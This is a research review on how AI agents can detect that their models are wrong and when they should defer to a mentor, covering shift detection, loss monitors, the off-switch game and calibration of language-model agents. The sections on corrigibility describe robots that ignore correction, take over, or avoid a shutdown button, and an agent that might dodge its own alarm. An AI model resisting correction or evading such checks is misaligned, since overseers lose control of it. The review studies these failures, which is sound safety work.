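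In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between features to detect dogs. This method ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. They also tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, scores based on uncertainty accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. These scores also treated familiar images containing several objects as strange, since more than one label could be right.

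Li and colleagues find that measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters does not solve the problem. As the training data grow, the posterior narrows and detection gets worse. The same effect makes the coin agent certain of a bias of 0.5.

Modelling the inputs directly is not enough to detect a shift reliably either. Suppose familiar readings are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 2 and −2 are then equally probable, so a score based on that probability is the same for both. If shifted readings have a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, a reading of 2 is about 7.4 times more probable after the shift than before it, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times less probable. The right score depends on what the new data will look like, which the agent does not know in advance.

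Training a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps when later inputs resemble them, but it can also make the model less accurate. In a test by Li and colleagues, teaching a network to be uncertain about such examples lowered its accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shifts.

Their strongest evidence concerns classifiers given new kinds of object. An agent that records x directly can easily notice that 2.5 lies outside the range from 0 to 1, but it cannot tell from this whether its line is correct at 2.5.

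### Shift as the main signal for caution

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut proposes that agents detect distribution shift or uncertainty and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action. He argues that people would not have deployed a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly later, the likely cause is a difference between training and deployment. He cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital and did worse on X-rays from others.

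The case for detecting distribution shift is strongest when the old data leave a question open. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a clear worktop and later finds a vase there. Its training doesn't establish whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A predictive test would need someone's reaction to a broken vase, but a shift detector could prompt the robot to ask before it acts.

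If only the distribution shifts, the agent may ask for help it does not need. This is reasonable if asking is little trouble, since the agent cannot know in advance that its line will still work. The agent never asks if its hypothesis class is wrong but the distribution stays the same. Plaut accepts this limit and places faults that were already present in training outside his framework. That is defensible if someone measured the training errors and found them tolerable, but it does not help the coin agent, which learns as it goes and has no earlier period of good performance to depart from.

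When both faults are present, the agent asks the mentor at first but may stop too soon. As the mentor's answers accumulate, inputs between 2 and 3 become familiar and the shift signal fades, even if the hypothesis class still has no curves.

Plaut and his collaborators tested rules for when an agent should ask for help in CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The two best rules were to ask when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and to ask with a fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors, including an ensemble of models, did no better than asking at random. Plaut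 suspects that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect. He also notes that asking at random works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game.

He and his colleagues also proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes can't be undone. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The similarity measure can leave out the same features as the hypothesis class. If a robot's description of the kitchen omits vases, the robot can't distinguish a worktop with a vase from one without, so it will have no reason to ask.

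## Every model fails a strong enough test: which errors matter

A robot that cannot represent vases asks for help too rarely, but an agent with a sensitive self-check and plenty of data asks too often. A chi-square test compares observed counts with the counts a model predicts. Joseph Berkson observed in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938) that the test's p-value is small if the sample is large enough. Real processes rarely match a simple model exactly, so more data eventually expose the mismatch.

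Enfascination's *The simplest demo that big data breaks p-value stats* shows this with a table of 162 observations that would fit a model of independence perfectly with one fewer observation. The p-value is above 0.99. Multiplying every count by 1,000 keeps the proportions the same but lowers the p-value to about 0.000000002.

Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.501 and an agent believes the bias is 0.5. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the agent's model with 80% probability after n tosses, where

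n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.001)² ≈ 1.96 million.

A robot that takes 100 readings a second collects about 2 million in five and a half hours. Yet if the agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess, its error reduces its average reward by at most 0.002 per toss. A sequential test will also reject the model eventually, though it needs at least 1.5 million tosses on average at the 5% level, by a limit that Agrawal and colleagues proved.

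An agent that defers whenever it has evidence that its hypothesis class is not exactly true will therefore end up deferring permanently. Repairing the model only postpones this. If someone changes the model's bias from 0.5 to 0.501 and the true bias is 0.5012, the next rejection is expected after about 49 million tosses. The rule also perversely makes an agent with more data defer sooner than an equally accurate agent with less.

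### A tolerance around the model

The simplest remedy is to test whether the model is close enough to the truth. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, and the null hypothesis becomes "the error is at most ε". For the coin, with ε = 0.02, the agent raises an alarm only if its whole confidence interval for the bias lies outside the range from 0.48 to 0.52. After 10,000 tosses with 5,300 1s, the 95% interval runs from 0.520 to 0.540 and just misses the range, so the agent raises an alarm. With 5,250 1s it does not. A coin with a bias of 0.501 will almost never set off this alarm, however long the agent watches. (An agent that checks repeatedly needs a wider interval that stays valid at every moment.)

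The tolerance makes real faults slower to detect. If the bias is 0.53, a test of whether it is exactly 0.5 has an 80% chance of detecting the error after about 2,200 tosses. The test with a tolerance needs nearly 20,000 tosses for the same chance, because it must distinguish 0.53 from 0.52.

A tolerance in units of probability is also hard to choose. Suppose an agent puts the risk of an accident at 1 in 1,000 and the true risk is 1 in 100. The error is only 0.009, well within a tolerance of 0.02, but the agent will have ten times as many accidents as it expects. The error matters because of the harm it causes, so it makes sense to set the tolerance in terms of harm.

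### Testing the loss instead of the fit

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, took this approach to models already in use. They argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, whereas an exchangeability martingale can raise an alarm at either. Their test works as follows:

1. The user chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance.
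2. Before deployment, the monitor uses labelled cases to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's normal average loss.
3. During use, it keeps a lower confidence bound on the average loss so far, which is valid at every moment.
4. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 test cases wrong. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the margin of uncertainty from 1,000 cases was about 2.5 percentage points. With that margin and a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that the error rate in use is above 17.5%. If the cases are independent, the designer can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%, whatever form the shift takes.

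The loss has to be bounded. This rules out surprise, which can be infinite, unless the designer makes further assumptions.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested whether its error rate rose by more than 10 points on altered ones. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person this is arguably the mildest change. In a second experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets omit the correct label too often. A designer judging the shifts by eye could easily have worried about the wrong ones.

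The test can also use a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%, instead of the model's earlier performance, so it is useful for an agent whose class was wrong from the start. Suppose an agent always guesses 1 on the alternating coin, and its designer allows it to be wrong at most 20% of the time. A gambler who bets that the error rate is 50% multiplies the stake by 2.5 for each wrong guess and by 0.625 for each right one. The gambler's wealth passes 20 at toss 11. Unlike a comparison of actual with expected surprise, this test does not depend on the agent's forecasts.

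Under a changing distribution, though, the test measures the average loss since the start, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If a model is wrong 10% of the time for 10,000 cases and 50% of the time afterwards, its overall error rate does not reach 17.5% until 2,308 cases after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that one can instead start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. This gives a weaker guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases, but the chance of ever having one no longer has a small upper bound.

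### When nobody reports the outcome

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor needs the right answers for at least some cases, though they can arrive late. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that keep adjusting to new inputs without ever receiving the right answers. The loss can't be computed without those answers, so the monitor uses the model's own uncertainty instead, measured as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to its top answer.

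The monitor flags every input on which this uncertainty exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold on old labelled data so that the flags pick out wrong answers as well as possible, and sets it again whenever the model changes. Suppose it flags 30% of new inputs, and that inputs it flagged but the model got right made up 8% of all the old data. Its estimate is then that at least 30 − 8 = 22% of the new answers are wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

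This conclusion holds only if the rate of mistaken flags on new inputs is at most the old rate plus the rate of errors that the monitor fails to flag. The condition fails if the model has become less confident but is right about all the new inputs. The monitor then still estimates an error rate of 22% and raises a false alarm. If the model is instead confidently wrong about everything, the monitor flags nothing and raises no alarm. The condition is still met, because every error is unflagged, but the resulting lower bound on the error rate is useless.

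So a model's faults can keep this monitor from detecting them. Schirmer and colleagues tested an extreme case by making a model adapt so fast that it gave every image the same label. The monitor detected the rise in errors soon afterwards, probably because it resets its threshold by running the changed model on the old labelled images, where the collapse is obvious. A model that still did well on the old images but was confidently wrong about new ones would be harder to detect.

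In the main experiments, with a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when heavy noise made the images much harder to classify. It raised no alarm on clean images or on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. For models that adapt only their last layer, uncertainty was a poor guide and the alarm failed under severe shifts. A measure of how far an input lay from the typical member of any class worked better. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition on mistaken flags takes labelled new data, which the monitor is meant to do without, and that its delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

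### Penalising underestimated risk but not caution

Average loss treats a hundred small losses the same as one large loss with the same total. Bank regulators care more about large losses and want to know whether a bank's forecasts understate them. Banks used to report mainly Value-at-Risk, a level that the day's loss should exceed on, say, only 1% of days. Rules issued in 2019 replaced it with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds such a level. Expected shortfall is harder to check. According to *On E-Backtesting* (2026), earlier tests of it often rely on restrictive assumptions, need a sample size fixed in advance, or reach their stated false-alarm rate only in very large samples.

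Ruodu Wang, writing in *ERCIM News* in 2026, describes a method called e-backtesting that he developed with Qiuqi Wang and Johanna Ziegel. It bets against a bank's forecasts every day and accumulates the winnings in an e-process, so a regulator can look at the result at any time. If L is the day's loss, q the forecast of Value-at-Risk and s the forecast of expected shortfall for the worst 2.5% of days, a suitable ticket pays

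max(L − q, 0) / (0.025 × (s − q)).

Suppose the true Value-at-Risk is 2% of the portfolio, the true expected shortfall is 3%, and the bank reports Value-at-Risk correctly. If it also reports expected shortfall correctly, the ticket pays 1 on average and the bet is fair. If it reports an expected shortfall of 2.5%, the ticket pays 2 on average and the gambler profits over time. If it reports a cautious 4%, the ticket pays 0.5 on average and the gambler loses money or declines to bet, so caution never counts against the bank. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) adapts the method to banks that report only expected shortfall.

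Wang reports results for the NASDAQ Composite share index from 2005 to 2021. The method decisively rejected two simple kinds of forecast within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Forecasts that allowed for more frequent extreme losses lasted longer, but evidence eventually built up against them too. When the researchers raised the best of these forecasts by 10%, the method did not reject it. The increase did not make the underlying model more correct, but it made the forecasts more likely to overstate risk than understate it.

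The same asymmetry would suit an agent that has to avoid harm, provided that excessive caution is penalized. A bank that exaggerates its risk, for example, has to hold more capital. Without a similar penalty, a useless agent that forecasts disaster after every action would always pass the test.

### Losses that have not happened yet

The simple forecasts failed the test only after the crisis had begun because the test uses large losses as evidence. In banking, the worst 2.5% of trading days occur about six times a year, but an agent's worst outcome may never have happened.

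Suppose everyday mistakes add about 1 to an agent's loss at each step, and an accident that would add 1,000,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at each step. On average, the accident adds 10 per step, ten times as much as all the everyday mistakes. But there is a 99% chance that it does not happen in the first 1,000 steps, and until it does, a loss monitor records only the everyday mistakes.

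A designer could reverse the burden of proof by letting the agent act alone only once the upper bound on its average loss is low enough. By the rule of three, the agent would need about 300,000 steps without an accident to show that its average loss from accidents is at most 10 per step. For rare catastrophes, the estimate of harm has to come from a source other than the agent's own losses.

### Accurate losses for a set of decisions

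A loss monitor judges the decisions an agent has already made. Decision calibration, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced, asks whether forecasts can be trusted for a whole set of possible decisions. Let p̂ be the forecast for a case, δ a rule that picks an action from the forecast, and ℓ the loss. The forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of losses if

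E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

for every loss in the set and every rule that is optimal for some loss in the set. Here Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast. The left side is the average loss that someone would expect from the forecasts, and the right side is the average loss they would actually suffer. If the two agree, users can also be sure that they would not do better on average by following a rule designed for another loss in the set.

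Suppose 60% of a clinic's patients are healthy, 30% have disease B and 10% have disease C. A model gives every patient a 60% chance of being healthy, but a 10% chance of having B and a 30% chance of having C. Needless treatment does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a disease untreated does 10.

| Action | Loss the forecasts imply | True average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A treatment for both diseases | 0.6 | 0.6 |
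| A drug for B only | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| A drug for C only | 1.6 | 3.6 |

While the clinic chooses between the first two actions, the error is harmless. If the general treatment becomes unavailable, the same error leads the clinic to choose the wrong drug and more than doubles its losses. Zhao and colleagues mention changes in the available treatments as one reason a user's losses may change. An agent that ignores an error because it doesn't affect its current decisions should recheck that error whenever its options or goals change.

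One special case of decision calibration resembles deference. Suppose a user can either give an answer or say "I don't know". A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a fixed loss between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that forecasts are reliable for this choice, for every value of that fixed loss, exactly when they have confidence calibration. This means, for example, that the top answer is right in 80% of the cases where its forecast probability is 80%. If asking a mentor has a loss of 0.3, an agent with such forecasts should answer the 80% cases itself, since its expected loss is only 0.2.

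Requiring accurate loss estimates for every conceivable decision brings back the original problem, because it amounts to full calibration of the forecast, which can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. If the number of actions is limited, the amount grows much more slowly. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation can still be infeasible, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximation. They tested it on a model that classifies skin lesions into seven types, with a hypothetical hospital using the forecasts to decide whether to treat. The hospital's true losses were generally much larger than the forecasts implied, and after recalibration the two nearly matched.

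The guarantee covers only averages, and only for rules that depend on the forecast alone. An agent that forecasts 0.5 on every toss of the alternating coin is therefore decision calibrated for every loss, although it could do far better.

### World models that only need to get values right

An agent that plans several steps ahead needs a world model, and here too some errors are harmless. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define which ones. A value function v gives each situation a number for how good it is to be there. For a policy π, the Bellman operator computes the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of where it leads:

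T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ].

Here s is the current situation, a is the action that π picks, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every pair of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose a robot's next move takes it to the left shelf with probability 0.5, the right shelf with probability 0.4, or the stairs with probability 0.1. Both shelves are worth 10 and the stairs 0, and there is no immediate reward or discounting. The true value of the move is 9.

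| Model | Left shelf | Right shelf | Stairs | Value of the move | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.53 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.05 |

Model 1 confuses the shelves, and a good sequential test could reject it in fewer than ten moves on average. But the model is value equivalent to the truth, so the robot loses nothing by using it. If the robot's class contained only these two models, Bayes' rule would favour model 2, which has the smaller divergence. The robot would then turn down this move for a safe alternative worth 8.5. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that the best-fitting model may predict values wrongly even when another model in the class predicts them perfectly. In their experiments on small control tasks, models fitted to values led to better policies than models fitted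 to observations, especially when the models had to be very simple.

This reassurance applies only to the value functions in the set. If the robot later has to fetch a parcel from the left shelf, only that shelf is worth 10, so the true value of the move is 5, but model 1 gives 1. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models and can shrink it until only the true model remains. In this example, the two value functions are enough to determine all three probabilities.

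Someone also has to choose the sets, and an agent that uses its own model to choose them may leave out the cases where the model is wrong. The agent with options A and B sees no reason to include the policy of always choosing B, so its model passes. If the set included that policy, the model would fail, because it predicts at most 0.5 per choice but the true value is 0.9. A designer can prevent this by including policies the agent would reject, such as the mentor's, and outcomes that people care about, even if the agent doesn't expect them. The agent still needs data on those policies to discover the error.

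## From an alarm to a decision to defer

An alarm can be correct and still be a poor reason to defer. The robot that confused two shelves had a wrong model, but no mentor could have improved on its choice. Whether to defer depends on the loss if the agent acts, the loss if the mentor acts, and the burden of asking.

### The standard rule

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains systems to pass some cases to an expert. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the best policy is to defer when

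agent's expected loss > mentor's expected loss + cost of asking.

The agent should defer when the expert's advantage in accuracy outweighs the penalty for asking, not whenever it is unsure. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.05 for asking. If the agent and the expert each have a 40% chance of misreading a blurred image, the agent should classify the image itself. But it should defer on a clear image if its own chance of error is 10% and the expert's is 1%.

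Timing matters too. Lin and colleagues point out that two agents can be equally likely to fail even though only one can still be helped. For example, a quick question might be enough to help one agent, while the other has already deleted a file it needs.

After an alarm, the rule has a problem because both expected losses come from the model under suspicion. After 200 tosses, for example, the coin agent still expects a mentor who knows the pattern to guess barely better than it does. So it would not ask if asking carried even a small penalty, although a sequential test has already rejected all nine biases.

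### What a check is worth

A designer can instead take the figures from outside the model, for example from records of similar agents. Suppose these records show that 10% of such agents have a wrong model, and that a self-check raises an alarm for 60% of wrong models and 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 agents, 100 have a wrong model, and 60 of these raise an alarm. So do 45 of the other 900. An alarm therefore raises the chance of a wrong model to 60/105, or about 57%. Of the 895 agents that raise no alarm, 40 have a wrong model, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

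Now suppose that acting on a wrong model leads to a loss of 100, acting on a right one leads to no loss, and the mentor never errs. If asking leads to a loss of 1, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong model is above 1%. It should ask even when the check raises no alarm, because acting then has an expected loss of 4.5. The check has no value in this case, since its result never changes the decision.

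| Cost of asking | Best policy without the check | Best policy with the check | Expected loss the check saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always ask | Always ask | 0 |
| 5 | Always ask | Ask after an alarm | 0.5 |
| 20 | Never ask | Ask after an alarm | 3.9 |
| 60 | Never ask | Never ask | 0 |

If asking reduces the payoff by 1, the check would have to detect more than 91% of wrong models for the absence of an alarm to justify acting. The detection rate depends on which faults occur. If every fault were observationally equivalent to one of the agent's hypotheses, the result of the check might leave the chance of a wrong model at 10%.

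### Uncertainty about what a person wants

Some researchers have looked for a reason to defer within the agent's own goals. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person approve or stop it. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but does not know the value U that the action has for her. Switching off has a value of 0. If she approves exactly when U is at least 0, proposing is never worse than the robot's other options. Its advantage over the better of them is

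Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }.

Deferring lets the robot avoid harmful actions, which is a gain over acting directly, and carry out useful ones, which is a gain over switching itself off. The advantage of deferring over the better of those two alternatives is the smaller of the two gains, and it is positive as long as the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

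*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant that might book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Proposing it first is worth 18, because the person approves 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and proposing first is worth 40.5, so the assistant has much less to gain by proposing first.

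The gain from deferring can disappear if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In Neth's second case, the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking if the person answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, it would still value the booking at 2.8 after she refused.

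Such an assistant has a reason not to be bound by her answer, though no reason to avoid hearing it. Neth accepts that not being bound may be reasonable if the assistant's beliefs about her are sound. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify a person's goals correctly, and specifying the right prior over those goals is presumably just as hard.

### When the right possibility is missing

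*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), following Nate Soares and colleagues, defines a system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite incentives to resist. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty about what people want does not make a robot corrigible if its model contains certain errors.

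In one example, a robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan whose value depends on an unknown parameter θ, which has two equally probable values. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error in the robot's reward function.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky plan | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot is as uncertain about θ as a sound one, but for every value of θ it considers the risky plan better than the safe plan and better than shutting down, which is worth 0. It can learn only about θ from a person's orders, so they cannot change its choice. The 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1 contributes −2.5 to the expected result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected result is at most −0.6 whatever the person orders. Uncertainty therefore leads to deference only if the agent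 thinks the person could be right to object.

Carey also shows how a wrong world model can make the detection rule of Milli and colleagues fail. Under that rule, a robot obeys at first and takes over if its model explains the orders well. Suppose a person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot's world model represents both as the same action. The robot seems to predict every order perfectly, so it takes over. If it carries out the worse action whenever it chooses this merged action, it will keep doing so indefinitely. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will never obey that order.

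### A fixed rule for handing over

Designers can also make the agent hand over control regardless of its expected-value calculation. In Carey's example, they could hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person then orders the safe plan first and a shutdown second. A sound robot earns 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order but obeys the second and earns 0, so the expected result is 0.9. A self-check could work the same way, with the mentor taking over after any alarm. With a threshold of 20, the coin agent would hand over at toss 9, even though it would expect no benefit from doing so under its own model.

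A fixed rule is not enough if the agent can avoid triggering it. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty robot takes a route on which nobody can stop it, and the expected result is again negative. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not help, because robots without the fault then shut down too. Carey also considers giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward. An agent with a self-check could have a similar incentive. If it expects a handover to lower its reward, it may favour actions whose results its model predicts well, which would prevent the alarm from going off.

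Carey proposes a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system. The agent should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the agent's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one. A module that ran a self-check would also need its own record of what happened, because a check based on the robot's merged action would miss the error.

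When the alarm is false, a fixed rule replaces a good decision with the mentor's, which may be worse. Suppose the hotel assistant is right that the booking's value lies between −10 and 90, but the person answers wrongly 10% of the time. Following her answer earns 36.4 on average, while booking at once earns 40. If the true range is instead −90 to 10, following her answer earns −3.6 and booking at once earns −40. So following her answer is better if the chance that the assistant has made this error about the range is above 9%.

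With the earlier base rates, the assistant should follow her answer after an alarm, when the chance is 57%, and book at once after silence, when it is 4.5%. This is still an expected-value calculation and depends on accurate figures, but the designer does it in advance, using figures that the assistant's model cannot distort.

Whether deferring is worthwhile also depends on how long the handover lasts. If a wrong model would cause a loss of 100 over a job of 1,000 decisions, and each decision handed to the mentor causes a loss of 1, handing over the whole job would lose 1,000, ten times as much as using the wrong model. Ending the handover once someone has examined the model would limit the loss from a false alarm, but only if that person can tell whether the alarm was false.

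### Mentors who share errors or have too much to do

A mentor may share the agent's error. With the earlier costs, if the check raises no alarm, asking the mentor is worthwhile only if the mentor shares fewer than 78% of the agent's errors. Another AI model trained on the same data might share more than that. Lin and colleagues cite work by Martinez in which panels of specialists improved calibration on medical questions because specialists err more independently than copies of one generalist.

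Mentors also have limited time. If one mentor oversees 1,000 agents with the earlier base rates, the self-checks will produce 105 alarms, 45 of them false. A mentor who has time to examine only 50 of these alarms will find about 29 of the 100 wrong models. Delay can be as harmful as a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues describe a study of safety-critical systems by Zhang and colleagues, which found that out-of-date data, unclear handovers to people and slow coordination contributed more to several failures than model errors did.

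Which cases a model defers can make the mentor less accurate. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with only 3.21% of the training images belonging to the rarer class. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked people to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. After exclusions, the study had 226 participants. Half the galaxies were smooth for one group, 90% for a second, and 10% for a third. People classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced group and 62% in the 90% group. More generally, people did worse on whichever class was more common. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the interaction between group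 and type of galaxy was (p < 0.001).

Research on airport screening would suggest the opposite, since screeners tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after long runs of the same answer. In the skewed groups, changes of answer were less accurate after longer runs, but this analysis was exploratory. The study recruited participants online and required no expertise, so trained mentors might respond differently.

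Still, the result complicates the standard rule, because the mentor's expected loss can depend on which other cases the agent sends. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and asking adds no loss. An agent with a 33% chance of misclassifying a smooth galaxy should then defer to someone from the balanced group, whose error rate is 28%, but not to someone who has seen mostly smooth galaxies, whose error rate is 38%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test whether this helps.

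### Language-model agents

Agents built on large language models can defer based on their estimated chance of success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies the standard rule while a model is still reasoning. The model hands over to a stronger one when the expected loss from continuing exceeds that from deferring. Shaikh proves that, under certain assumptions, the best policy is to defer when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold that changes over time. How well this policy works in practice depends on how good the estimate is.

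Lin and colleagues tested such estimates in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents had up to 50 steps to complete a task. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its next action and estimated its chance of completing the task. They compared the estimated chance of completion with a simple forecast based only on the number of steps taken. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a random step from a successful attempt gets a higher estimate than one from a failed attempt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

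| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Stated chance minus actual success rate, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Stated chance minus actual success rate, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
| Ranking score of the stated chance | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Ranking score of the step count | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Average confidence in the action that was the first error | 86% | 84% |
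| Success rate of attempts containing an error | 10% | 8% |

The number of steps taken predicted the outcome better than either model's stated chance of success, and Llama's estimates tended to be higher in attempts that failed. Both models were also confident when they made their first error, which came about a third of the way through an attempt for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. A trigger based on low confidence in the next action would probably have missed many of these errors. In about 60% of attempts with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, but it often had too few steps left to finish.

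The results varied between tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, its stated chances ranked attempts better than the step count did. But they were about 25 points too high early in an attempt and further off later. Lin and colleagues measured these signals without handing over any decisions, so their experiments do not show how much deference would have helped. They also tested only mid-sized models on the long household tasks.

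A good estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents went ahead despite uncertainty about their surroundings. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found the opposite problem in all seven models it tested, which sometimes consulted an expert even when this guaranteed a lower score. At the highest waiting cost, the rate of asking ranged from 20.8% to 94.1%. The rate also varied between conditions in which consulting had the same expected score, which suggests the models were responding to something other than the costs and benefits in the standard rule.
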